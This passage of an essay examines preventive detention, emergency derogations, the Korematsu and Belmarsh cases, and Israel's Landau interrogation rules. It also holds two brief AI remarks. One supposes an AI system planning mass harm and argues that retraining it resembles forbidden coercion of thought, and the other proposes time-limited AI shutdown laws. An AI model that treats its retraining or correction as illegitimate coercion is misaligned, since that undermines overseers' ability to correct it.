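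*Holder* is almost the reverse of *Dennis*, because the law requires an act, providing support, but no evil intention. *Political Speech in the 21st Century* (Heins, 2013) compares *Holder* with *Scales v. United States* (1961), in which the Court allowed the conviction of an active Communist only because he had shared the party's violent aims. In *Holder*, the gravity of the danger affected how the Court treated the evidence. The plaintiffs said that lessons in peaceful dispute resolution would not help anyone to kill. The Court deferred to Congress and the executive on this factual question, partly because judges lack expertise in national security and partly because conclusions in that field must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

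The justices in *Holder* did not say whether the law could constitutionally apply to other kinds of speech. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups*, Chief Justice John Roberts also declined to suggest that Congress could ban independent speech that happened to benefit a terrorist group, or extend the same ban to support for domestic organisations. The decision also does not settle how far judges should defer to the government when it says that a person is dangerous but cannot point to any support he has given.

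The Court had once deferred almost completely, with terrible results. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised military commanders to exclude anyone they chose from areas they considered vulnerable to spies and saboteurs. General John DeWitt, who commanded the western states, used this power to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the Pacific coast. The army sent about 120,000 people to camps, most of them American citizens.

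DeWitt did not claim to know what any of them intended. Iyeki (2017) quotes his recommendation to the secretary of war, which described the Japanese as an "enemy race" whose "racial strains are undiluted" even in people born in America. DeWitt also argued that the absence of any sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". This reasoning is worse than Hand's. If sabotage and its absence both prove a plot, no evidence could clear anyone. Months without an attack should have made DeWitt think sabotage was at least a little less likely.

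A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a US-born citizen, of staying in the forbidden area. Nobody disputed his loyalty. He had never left the country and had registered for the draft. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six to three, accepting the military's judgement that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. The government at least had to prove an agreement and an intention in *Dennis*, but it proved neither against Korematsu, and the Court accepted the gravity of a possible invasion in their place.

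In 1983, Korematsu's lawyers reopened the case. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives, they had found that the government deliberately suppressed or destroyed intelligence reports that Japanese Americans posed no military threat. In one document, according to Time's *Righting a racial wrong*, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had found no evidence for the War Department's claim that people on the coast were signalling to Japanese warships. The government would not admit misconduct but did not defend the conviction. In *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "tantamount to a confession of error" and set the conviction aside.

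Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving detainee $20,000, and in 2018 the Supreme Court said that *Korematsu* had been wrong on the day it was decided. The payments resemble the compensation that Mendlow's boat owner owes for damaging a dock in a storm, but the danger used to justify the detentions was not real.

Judges have good reasons to defer on military questions, which generals understand better than they do. But the officials who told the Court that the danger was grave also controlled the evidence that there was none, and the justices could not weigh that evidence because they never saw the reports.

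### Britain's smaller acts

British lawmakers have mostly redefined the required act instead of asking judges to weigh the gravity of a danger against the absence of one. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to prepare for terrorism. A person is guilty if he intends to commit or assist acts of terrorism and "engages in any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". Prosecutors need not show that he had chosen a particular target, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. If the same rule applied to robbery, the man arrested within a yard of the sub-post office would have been guilty as soon as he picked up the imitation gun, and perhaps earlier, when he looked up the opening hours.

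Parliament created control orders in 2005 for suspects who could not be prosecuted, after judges had ruled against the detention of foreign suspects under a declared emergency. The home secretary could impose a long curfew, an electronic tag and limits on visitors and internet use, and needed only reasonable grounds to suspect that the person had been involved in terrorism-related activity. Breaking the conditions was a crime. Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures replaced control orders from the end of 2011. They too depend on terrorism-related activity, but the home secretary need only reasonably believe that it took place, which is a weaker standard than proof. A judge reviews the decision, and the suspect may never see some of the evidence. An order can now last for up to five years.

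Ministers have used these powers sparingly. Control orders applied to 52 men, and the number of people under the newer measures at any one time has generally been in single figures, with none in early 2014. The reason may be as much the cost of watching each suspect closely as official restraint.

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that a state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, but they worry about both methods. Criminalising conduct so far ahead of any attack gives people little chance to change their minds, and civil orders backed by criminal penalties let the state avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. The second objection seems more serious, because prosecutors under section 5 must still prove the intention to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, however trivial the act, while a minister can impose an order without doing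 so.

Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, an American legal philosopher, thinks that laws against preparation use punishment to prevent harm. With Larry Alexander, the critic of thresholds, she has argued that people deserve punishment only once they have unleashed a risk they can no longer control, which someone who is still preparing has not done. But in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011), she argues that a responsible person who has culpably set out to do harm can make himself liable to restraint by the state, much as an attacker makes himself liable to defensive force. This is more honest than calling the restraint a punishment, and it gives the state a reason to release him when the danger has passed, though it could also give the state a reason to hold him longer than any sentence would last.

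How far section 5 preserves a meaningful act requirement depends on how much the act adds to the other evidence. If the laboratory worker carried a vial out to his car, that would add a good deal to the evidence in his diary. Looking up a bus timetable would add almost nothing, yet it could satisfy section 5 if he did it as part of the plan.

Lawmakers could instead require an act that is itself good evidence of the plan. The Model Penal Code, model legislation that many American states have drawn on, does this for attempted crimes by requiring a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. The step can come well before the last moment. Scouting the target can qualify, as can possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances. Such a rule would miss some careful plotters, because acts like taking flying lessons or buying fertiliser usually have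 innocent explanations. But it would let the police stop the man with the vial long before he opened it, without criminalising people who write something terrible and then do something ordinary, such as catching a bus.

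## What do emergency powers allow, and what do they leave untouched?

Britain's preparation offence and the Model Penal Code are laws for ordinary times, but in an emergency a government may also suspend some of the rights it has promised by treaty to respect. Lawyers call this derogation, and it is the closest thing international law has to an agreed exception for catastrophes. A government can derogate from the right to liberty but not from freedom of thought, and detaining someone for an intention affects both rights.

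### How a government suspends a right

The main global treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. Article 4, its derogation clause, lets states suspend some rights during an emergency. According to a UN training manual, *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency*, Britain proposed the clause in 1947, arguing that without one a state at war might suspend the whole treaty. Chile objected that the draft was so vague that it "would permit every kind of abuse". France suggested two of the main safeguards, a list of rights that no state could suspend and a requirement to proclaim the emergency officially.

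The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out how the body that monitors the treaty interprets the clause. A government that wants to derogate must meet these conditions:

1. There is a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation.
2. The government has officially proclaimed it, following its own constitution.
3. Each measure goes no further than the situation strictly requires, in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it does.
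4. No measure discriminates solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breaches the state's other international obligations.
5. The government immediately tells the other parties to the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why. It must notify them again if it extends the measures or ends them.

The treaty sets no fixed time limit on emergency measures, but they must be temporary, and the government's main aim must be to return to normal.

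The third condition is the most demanding, because a government has to justify each measure as well as the emergency. The committee thinks the limits on movement and assembly that the treaty allows in normal times are generally enough, even after a natural disaster or a major industrial accident. A government that wanted to detain the laboratory worker for what he wrote in his diary would therefore have to explain why taking away his key would not be enough.

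### Why freedom of thought is on the list

A non-derogable right is one that a treaty forbids states to suspend, even in an emergency. The Covenant's list includes the right to life; freedom of thought, conscience and religion; and the bans on torture, slavery, retroactive criminal laws, and imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract.

In paragraph 11 of the general comment, the committee gives two reasons for including rights on the list. Some, like the ban on torture, are so fundamental that no state may set them aside by treaty or otherwise. Others are included because suspending them "can never become necessary", such as the ban on imprisonment for debt and freedom of thought.

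The second reason is a claim about emergencies, not about the value of thought. It is obviously right about debt, since jailing debtors does not stop a flood or an invasion. It is also right about governments that ban a creed or force people to recant. It is less obvious when the thought is a plan to release a virus, and the committee does not discuss that case. Still, anyone who wants an exception has to show more than the size of the disaster. They have to describe a situation in which the authorities could avert it only by acting against the thought itself, and there is nearly always something else to act on, such as a key, a freezer or a network connection. Mendlow doubts that any state could show this.

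The right to liberty is not on the list of non-derogable rights, but a government cannot suspend it entirely. The committee holds that no emergency can justify arbitrary detention, secret detention or abandoning the presumption of innocence. Under paragraph 16, a detainee must still be able to ask a court to decide "without delay" whether the detention is lawful, because the non-derogable rights depend on this review. For example, a ban on torture does little to protect a prisoner if no judge can find out where he is.

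The European Convention on Human Rights has a shorter list of protections that governments may never suspend. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), these are the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, and the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war. The list omits freedom of thought, but the Court's *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) calls the right to hold a belief "absolute and unconditional", unlike the right to act on it or display it.

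The European Convention on Human Rights does not list freedom of thought among the rights that a government can never suspend, although the European Court of Human Rights treats the inner freedom as absolute. Ukraine's wartime derogation covered freedom of thought until April 2024, when the government withdrew that part. The omission probably makes little difference to the inner freedom, because a derogation must be consistent with the state's other international obligations. Nearly every European state has also joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids suspending freedom of thought.

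### Suspending liberty because of a thought

Suppose a government has properly proclaimed an emergency and detains the laboratory worker for two months because of his diary. The government may suspend his right to liberty but not his freedom of thought, and it has detained him because of what he intends. General Comment 29 does not settle whether this is lawful, and the rules can be read in two ways.

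On the narrower reading, it matters which right the detention restricts. The worker can think whatever he likes in his cell, and nobody is trying to change his mind. The diary is evidence of what he may do, just as a blood test is evidence that someone may infect others. The European guide gives some support to this reading. Its examples of forbidden interference are dictating what a person believes and coercing him into changing his beliefs. According to the guide, Article 9 also doesn't cover every opinion or conviction, so it might not cover a plan to kill people.

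On the broader reading, whether detention burdens his freedom of thought depends on why the government is detaining him. If a government locked up everyone of a certain faith because it thought the faith made people dangerous, hardly anyone would accept that it had burdened only their liberty, even though they could still believe what they liked in their cells. A right to think freely is worth little if the state may imprison people for what they think. An intention to kill is much better evidence of danger than a faith, but if Wallace-Wolf is right that even odious intentions belong to the *forum internum*, better evidence does not remove the protection.

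The terms of release may matter more than either reading suggests. If the government will release the worker only when he is no longer dangerous, and only his intention makes him dangerous, he has to change his mind to get out. That looks very much like coercing him into changing it, which even the narrower reading forbids. A patient in quarantine faces no such pressure, because he cannot recover by changing his mind. The government could avoid the problem by releasing the worker after a short, fixed period, or as soon as the laboratory has secured the virus. Roberts (2019) challenges the usual assumption that a clear line separates the absolute inner freedom from the limited outer one, and this kind of detention illustrates the difficulty of drawing that line.

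These treaties protect human beings, so they do not cover the AI system with a plan for mass harm. But if the system were a moral patient, the same distinction would give another reason to treat retraining as a deeper intrusion than suspension, because retraining resembles the coercion that no emergency permits. Keeping the system switched off until it agreed to be retrained would also resemble that coercion.

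The European Court of Human Rights has looked for conduct even during an emergency. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France used its emergency law to confine people to their home areas, including two activists whom officials suspected of planning violence at that year's climate summit. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the court upheld the order against one man but not the other. In the second man's case, the court's French summary refers to the need for conduct or acts that make the risk concrete. According to the summary, France's derogation did not cover his order, which had nothing to do with fighting terrorism and was not strictly required. In *Pagerie v. France* (2023), the court had already accepted thirteen months of restrictions on a radicalised Islamist, including a night-time curfew and reporting to the police three times a day, partly because French courts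 could review the measures effectively and the authorities regularly checked whether they were still necessary.

### The Belmarsh cases

Britain tested these limits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government wanted to hold foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport because they might be tortured at home, and often could not prosecute for lack of admissible evidence. Detaining them indefinitely would have breached the right to liberty, so in November 2001 ministers declared that al-Qaeda threatened the life of the nation and derogated from that right. A new law let the home secretary certify foreigners as suspected international terrorists and imprison them without trial. The government detained sixteen people, many of them in London's high-security Belmarsh prison.

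The home secretary had to suspect each detainee of some involvement in terrorism or some link with a terrorist group, so this was not quite detention for an intention. But the evidence could be very weak. The special tribunal that heard the appeals said the test fell "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities", according to the European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The tribunal could rely on hearsay from an unidentified informant and on secret evidence that the detainee never saw.

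The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 2004. Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Hope thought that an attack was not yet imminent but that the threat of one was an emergency in itself. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He believed that terrorists might kill many people, but not that they could destroy the country's institutions or its existence as a community. He wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

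The majority nevertheless ruled against the detentions, because the measure did not fit the danger. The law applied only to foreigners, although British citizens posed the same kind of threat. Intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan. Detainees were also free to leave for any country that would take them, and two left, one for Morocco and the other for France. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why a government that believed a man could do serious harm would let him continue his plans from somewhere as close as France. The law could also cover suspects with no connection to the groups behind the emergency.

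There was also a milder alternative to detention. The tribunal had released one detainee on condition that he stay at home, wear an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day and have no computer or mobile phone. The government had to explain why similar conditions were not enough for the other detainees, and it had no persuasive answer.

The judges could declare the law incompatible with human rights but could not order anyone's release, so most of the detainees stayed in prison until March 2005, when control orders replaced detention. When the detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, the British government, unusually, disputed its own highest court's ruling and lost. The European judges agreed that there had been an emergency, since an attack could come without warning and a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". They also agreed that the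 detentions were disproportionate because they discriminated unjustifiably between foreigners and citizens.

The judges also rejected the government's broader argument that the ordinary right to liberty allows courts to balance a suspect's freedom against the public's safety. They replied that the European Convention lists every permissible ground for detention, and that a government cannot add another by appealing to a balance. Learned Hand's formula therefore does not apply in this part of European law. A government that wants to detain people preventively, without charging them, has to derogate openly from the Convention and defend both its claim of an emergency and the measure itself.

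The courts scrutinised the measure much more closely than the claim that there was an emergency. The European judges found it striking that Britain was the only member state to derogate in response to al-Qaeda, but they largely left it to the government to judge whether an emergency existed. If an attack counts as imminent whenever it might come without warning, almost any secret plot will qualify. The court has also never required an emergency to be short. Its guide gives two examples of governments that failed to show there was an emergency: the Greek military regime that seized power in 1967 and Armenia's government after protests over an election. Judges do apply the test for the measure more strictly as the danger recedes. Britain's bombing policy after 1941 lacked a test that tightened in this way.

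The victory was also narrow, because a government could try to meet the objection about discrimination by detaining citizens as well. The tribunal had seen "powerful arguments" for derogating, and thought that any such power should logically cover all suspects whom the government could not deport. Equal treatment is still a safeguard, because voters are less likely to tolerate indefinite detention when it could happen to them, but it does not show that detaining citizens and foreigners alike on weak evidence would be lawful. The objections about necessity are more useful for a catastrophe exception, since a government cannot meet them by detaining more people.

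### Who should decide?

In the Belmarsh cases, the government decided that there was an emergency, and judges decided how it could respond. Legal theorists disagree about whether this arrangement is right, and some doubt that law can control emergencies at all.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued in the 1920s that law cannot govern emergencies. Nobody can list in advance every danger a state may face or every measure it may need, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules no longer apply. Schmitt concluded that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He was right that no statute can define every emergency, but it does not follow that whoever declares one must be free of all rules. The British government declared an emergency, lost in court and changed the law. Schmitt could reply that it obeyed only because it chose to, and that a more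 frightened government might not have. That is possible, but the same is true of every other law that binds a government. Alan Greene, writing on the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2020), complains that Schmitt's maxim has made people overlook how derogation can protect rights. A government that derogates has to announce what it is doing, so courts and other states have something specific to examine.

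Ackerman (2004), an American constitutional scholar, accepts that governments need unusual powers after a terrorist attack, including some power to detain people on thin evidence, but wants those powers to expire quickly. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority in Congress could extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would take 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. At that point, 21 members of a 100-member chamber could end the emergency by voting against an extension. The British Parliament, by contrast, could renew the Belmarsh detentions every year by an ordinary majority, and some of the men were in prison for more than three years. Drafters of AI shutdown bills could borrow Ackerman's system of short extensions that need progressively larger majorities.

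*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) argues that Ackerman's scheme undermines itself. If the rule is an ordinary statute, a legislature frightened enough to need it may also be frightened enough to repeal it. Officials may also avoid declaring an emergency at all. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004), a reply to Ackerman, opens with the American attorney general John Ashcroft, who announced a campaign of preventive detention under existing laws after September 11. Ashcroft invoked Robert Kennedy, who was said to be ready to arrest a mobster for "spitting on the sidewalk". Such arrests satisfy the act requirement on paper, but the act has nothing to do with the danger. Requiring growing majorities to extend an emergency does not prevent these arrests, because they don't depend on declaring one.

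In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) proposes keeping emergency measures outside the law altogether. Officials who believe they must break the law to prevent a disaster may do so, but they must admit it openly, and the public then decides whether to ratify what they did. Ratification might mean a pardon, a jury's acquittal or a law passed afterwards to protect them. If the public refuses, the officials can go to prison or pay damages. Gross argues that this uncertainty makes officials think harder before they act. Under his proposal, the police chief who locks up a man because of his diary would have to answer for it later.

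The proposal responds to what Gross calls the "assumption of separation", the belief that a state can keep its counterterrorism measures apart from its ordinary law. Whether emergency rules tend to spread into normal life is a question for statistical studies of past emergencies, but if they do, it may be safer to leave the prohibition intact and let officials break it. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish this approach from political realism, the view that states in danger need not worry much about law. Gross wants the officials to know that they are breaking the law, and to say so.

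However, public ratification is a poor safeguard for unpopular people. American voters in 1942 would probably have approved the removal of Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast if President Roosevelt had asked them to. The public also has to know what happened, and officials who act in secret may never admit it. Gross's model works best when the facts come out soon afterwards, but voters, like the police chief, could not tell from the quiet month after the diarist's arrest whether the arrest had prevented anything.

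In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should mostly defer to the executive. They reason that liberty and security both matter, and that a sensible government will give up some liberty for more security when a threat grows. They accept that governments make mistakes, but see little reason to expect judges to improve matters by intervening, since judges have less information, act more slowly and are no less prone to panic. They also doubt that fear makes policy systematically worse, because it can make officials take a neglected danger seriously.

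Their argument is strongest on the size of a threat. Judges cannot run an intelligence service, and Jackson made a similar point in *Dennis*. But a judge who accepts the government's estimate of the danger can still ask what evidence there is against a particular person, why a milder measure would not work, and when the detention will end. The Law Lords needed no secret intelligence to notice that a suspected terrorist could leave Belmarsh for France, or that the law did not cover British suspects. In *Korematsu*, the executive's better information did not help the court, because the government withheld it.

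## Do exceptions made for emergencies stay limited?

Gross would rather have officials break the law openly than have legislators write an exception into it, because he doubts that a state can keep emergency measures separate from its ordinary law. Political scientists have looked in dozens of countries for evidence that such measures spread into ordinary law. Israel is an unusually well-documented case, because an official commission there approved force in interrogations in 1987, supposedly for extreme dangers, and the Supreme Court withdrew the permission twelve years later.

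### How an exception grows

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later do something you oppose. The first decision need not logically require the second. A legislature could have an excellent reason to let police detain a man who plans to release a virus, and no reason to let them detain one who plans to smash windows. But the first power might still lead to the second, because later voters and judges may not care about the distinction.

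An exception can widen when the definition of the danger loosens. Volokh's example is a rule of criminal procedure with an exception for especially serious crimes. Judges are reluctant to contradict a legislature that calls a crime serious, so they may apply the exception to more and more offences. The definition of "catastrophic" would probably broaden in the same way.

The standard of proof can also rise or fall. The British Parliament raised the standard for restricting terrorism suspects in stages, from reasonable suspicion to the balance of probabilities by 2015, then lowered it to reasonable belief in 2021.

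A power can also reach new targets because people object to unequal treatment. Some voters would prefer that nobody be subject to it, but would rather it apply to everyone than to one unpopular group. After the Law Lords' ruling on Belmarsh, Parliament introduced control orders, which were milder but applied to British citizens too.

Volokh uses a hypothetical vote on marijuana to show that a law can slide in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose marijuana is legal and changing the law takes 55% of voters. Some voters dislike a ban but dislike an unenforced ban even more.

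| Share of voters | Order of preference | Legal to mild ban | Mild ban to strict ban | Legal to strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal, mild, strict | No | No | No |
| 20% | Legal, strict, mild | No | Yes | No |
| 20% | Mild, legal, strict | Yes | No | No |
| 10% | Mild, strict, legal | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10% | Strict, legal, mild | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | Strict, mild, legal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
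| In favour | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A strict ban would fail if proposed directly, but it passes in two steps. The 20% whose first choice is a mild ban help bring about the result they like least. Something similar could happen with a curfew for suspected plotters. Once a few break it, people who never wanted the curfew may vote for prison sentences because they dislike seeing the law flouted.

*Government Growth*, by the economic historian Robert Higgs, describes a "ratchet effect" in which governments grow quickly in wars and depressions and then shrink, but not all the way back. Wartime powers remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Institutions can also come to depend on the threat they were set up to counter. An agency created to find plotters would have staff whose careers depended on there being plotters. The staff could sincerely overestimate the danger, since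 people who read threats all day will naturally think threats are common.

Finally, the public gets used to exceptions. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that many people take a law's existence as evidence that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Each extension also looks small beside the last one. A 2000 law let British police hold terrorism suspects without charge for seven days. The limit later rose to 14 days, and in 2006 to 28, which looked moderate because the government had wanted 90.

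These mechanisms could make an exception grow, but Volokh says they do not always operate. We also hear much more about powers that grew than about powers that stayed small, so we cannot tell from a list of examples how common growth is.

### Counting emergencies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), the best-known attempt to measure the danger, found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but put the figure at 59%, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the analysis.

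The two researchers explained the first version's method in an article for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They identified 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or collapse, using country ratings from a network of more than 3,000 experts. They then checked whether these cases coincided with declared emergencies, allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

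If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5% under an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. But in the first version's data, 86% of the democracies that declined substantially during an emergency went on to collapse.

It is harder to say whether the emergencies caused the decline. A leader who already wants to dismantle a democracy has an obvious reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt or an insurgency could cause both the emergency and the decline. The 2019 paper compares emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but can also make the patient worse. Turkey's emergency fits that description. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had been tightening its control of the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed,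 the government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting a coup and dismissed more than 140,000 people from their jobs. It probably could not have moved so fast without emergency powers.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged that 115 of them, about one in seven, broke the country's own rules. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, though this may only be because a stricter rule is easier to break. The count misses governments that change the rules first, as Viktor Orbán's government did in Hungary when it repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions.

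Two of the same researchers tried to avoid the problem of cause and effect by studying natural disasters, since a government can't create an earthquake as a pretext for declaring an emergency. They compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, scoring each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how much power it then gained. After adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more power. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this pattern.

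This counts against the view that emergency powers save lives, but it does not prove that they kill people. Even if earthquakes strike at random, countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt builders. The link between emergency powers and deaths was also no clearer in years when a government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves were causing deaths, one would expect the link to appear mainly when governments could use them.

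Earlier research on whether emergency clauses restrain governments is mixed. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments were less inclined to political repression if their constitutions had such a clause. But in 2004, Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found more human rights abuses where the clause put tighter limits on the executive. Countries with a history of abuse may write stricter clauses, or governments that find the legal route blocked may take an illegal one. These explanations have opposite implications for anyone drafting an exception, and neither finding shows which explanation is correct.

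The Israel Democracy Institute's 2026 study, *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. In each country, emergency measures helped to weaken democratic institutions. Leaders did not always need to declare an emergency formally, because decrees and talk of urgent danger could serve the same purpose. Hungary's government kept the country under successive emergencies from 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, and often used powers unrelated to the crisis it cited.

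The institute studied only countries where democracy had declined, so its findings can show how emergencies contribute to decline but not how often they do. According to the study, many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

### The Landau rules

In 1987, the Israeli government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court judge. It had emerged that interrogators of the General Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency, had for years used force on Palestinian suspects and lied about it in court. The commission wanted to replace this practice with one that was honest and limited.

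The Landau Commission said in its *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* that interrogators should rely mainly on psychological pressure and tricks, but that "a moderate degree of physical coercion" was sometimes unavoidable. It based this on the defence of necessity, which excuses someone who commits a crime to prevent a worse harm. According to Amnesty International's *Israel and the Occupied Territories* (1996), the commissioners used the extreme example of interrogators trying to find "a bomb about to explode in a building full of people". Pressure on the suspect would then be the lesser evil, though it must never amount to torture.

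The exception was already wider than the example, because the commissioners held that necessity applied before an attack was imminent, as long as one was likely to happen at any moment. In a country that faced frequent attacks, that condition could be met in almost any week. The commissioners put the detailed rules in a confidential part of the report, so outsiders could not check whether interrogators were following them. A committee of ministers revised the rules from time to time, and B'Tselem's *Torture during Interrogations* (1994) says that the committee permitted additional methods in November 1994.

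B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, estimated a few years later that the agency was interrogating between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and torturing about 85% of them. *Routine Torture* (Ginbar, 1998) gives this figure and describes the most common combination of methods, in which interrogators shackled a prisoner to a small tilted chair for long periods with a sack over his head, played loud music and kept him awake. Of 109 prisoners for whom the legal aid group HaMoked had clear information, 93, or 85%, had been through this or worse. These prisoners were HaMoked's clients, and people who had suffered badly were probably more likely to seek its help, so the estimate may be too high.

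The government's own figures also suggest that the exception did not stay limited. Interrogators were supposed to use violent shaking only in exceptional cases, and one prisoner had died of it. A United Nations expert quoted by Ginbar reported that Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said in 1995 that 8,000 people had been shaken. It is not plausible that all of them knew where a bomb was about to go off. JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners* reports that a government spokesman nevertheless maintained that interrogators used moderate physical pressure only in "very special instances".

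Omar Ghaneimat, a driver and father of seven, spent 45 days under this kind of interrogation in 1997. He later described sitting shackled in front of an air conditioner from a Thursday evening until the following Tuesday, because his interrogators had Monday off for a public holiday. Their taking the day off suggests that they did not think a bomb was about to explode. He eventually admitted to hiding a rifle several years earlier and was sentenced to ninety days. He needed an operation on his knee. Justice ministry investigators looked into his treatment and recommended no action, because their findings "did not indicate any deviation from the procedures".

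So interrogators applied an exception meant for a ticking bomb to a man with an old rifle, and officials who reviewed the case thought they had followed the rules. Other interviews suggest he was not unusual. B'Tselem (1992) interviewed 41 people about their interrogations and found that none had been suspected of the kind of terrorism that the commission had said justified force.

Judges could have intervened earlier. In November 1996, the Supreme Court ordered interrogators not to use force on a detainee, Muhammad Hamdan, then cancelled the order the next day. The government had shown three judges secret evidence that Hamdan knew about planned attacks. The judges did not ask which methods the interrogators intended to use. Their caution is understandable, since a wrong decision might have led to deaths, but every urgent case appears to carry that risk when a judge has to decide it overnight.

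In September 1999, the Supreme Court finally considered the practice as a whole and prohibited shaking, the painful chair position and sleep deprivation intended to break a prisoner. President Aharon Barak reasoned that necessity excuses a person who improvises in an unforeseen emergency, so it cannot authorise standing instructions, which an agency writes because it foresees the emergency. If the state wanted such a power, parliament would have to grant it by law. But an interrogator who used force could still plead necessity at his trial, and the attorney general could decide in advance when not to prosecute.

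The ruling replaced an exception built into the rules with something closer to Gross's model. It helped, but only partly. In 2007, B'Tselem and HaMoked published accounts from 73 Palestinians whom Israeli forces had arrested in 2005 and 2006. Seventeen cases involved beatings and fifteen involved more than 24 hours without sleep. The groups said such violence was no longer routine, but thought superiors were still approving it in advance. If so, officials had turned a defence for improvised acts back into a standing permission. The attorney general's power to promise not to prosecute made that easier.

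Interrogators were using violence long before the Landau rules of 1987, and a Palestinian uprising that broke out within weeks of the report sharply increased the number of arrests. Nobody knows how many people interrogators would have tortured without the rules. But for twelve years, the words "moderate" and "necessity", secret guidelines and ministerial supervision failed to confine the practice to anything like the case that was supposed to justify it.

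### Powers that governments gave back

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the fear of a ratchet is overdone. In *Accommodating emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule 2003), they object that people who believe in the ratchet never explain why a government's powers can rise but not fall. If voters dislike a power once the danger has passed, they can elect someone who will repeal it. Executives have gained power over the past century, but technology and a growing population may explain that better than a series of emergencies. Courts also greatly expanded individual rights over the same period.

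Higgs's own figures partly support them. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spending grew more than any other in his table, from 10.4% of the economy in 1913 to 64.1% in 1996. Britain's spending looks more like a ratchet. It rose from 12.7% in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, and never fell back to its old level in any later year he lists. War can make a government grow suddenly, but it can evidently grow just as much without one. Spending is also a poor guide to powers of detention, which cost little and can do great harm.

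The claim that nothing stops emergency powers from shrinking is less convincing. Volokh's example of a vote on marijuana shows one way a power can stay in place. Once the strict ban has passed, only 50% of voters would support repealing it, and repeal needs 55%. Secrecy also keeps powers in place, because voters cannot repeal rules they have never seen.

In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) also argue that emergencies often change things for the better. They point out that the American Civil War brought the end of slavery and the Great Depression brought social security. They are right that a crisis can end an unjust arrangement that nothing else would shift. But both changes lasted, so although they count against the idea that emergency changes are always bad, they lend some support to the idea that such changes are hard to reverse.

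Better evidence that emergency exceptions stay limited comes from governments that gave powers back. During the Second World War, Britain detained people without trial under Defence Regulation 18B, many of them because of their fascist associations. It dropped the power as soon as the war in Europe ended in May 1945. In India, Indira Gandhi ruled under an emergency from 1975 and amended the constitution to limit judges' power to review the emergency. She lost the 1977 election, and her opponents reversed the amendment. Britain's 28-day detention limit lapsed in January 2011 because Parliament had to renew it every year and a new government chose not to seek renewal.

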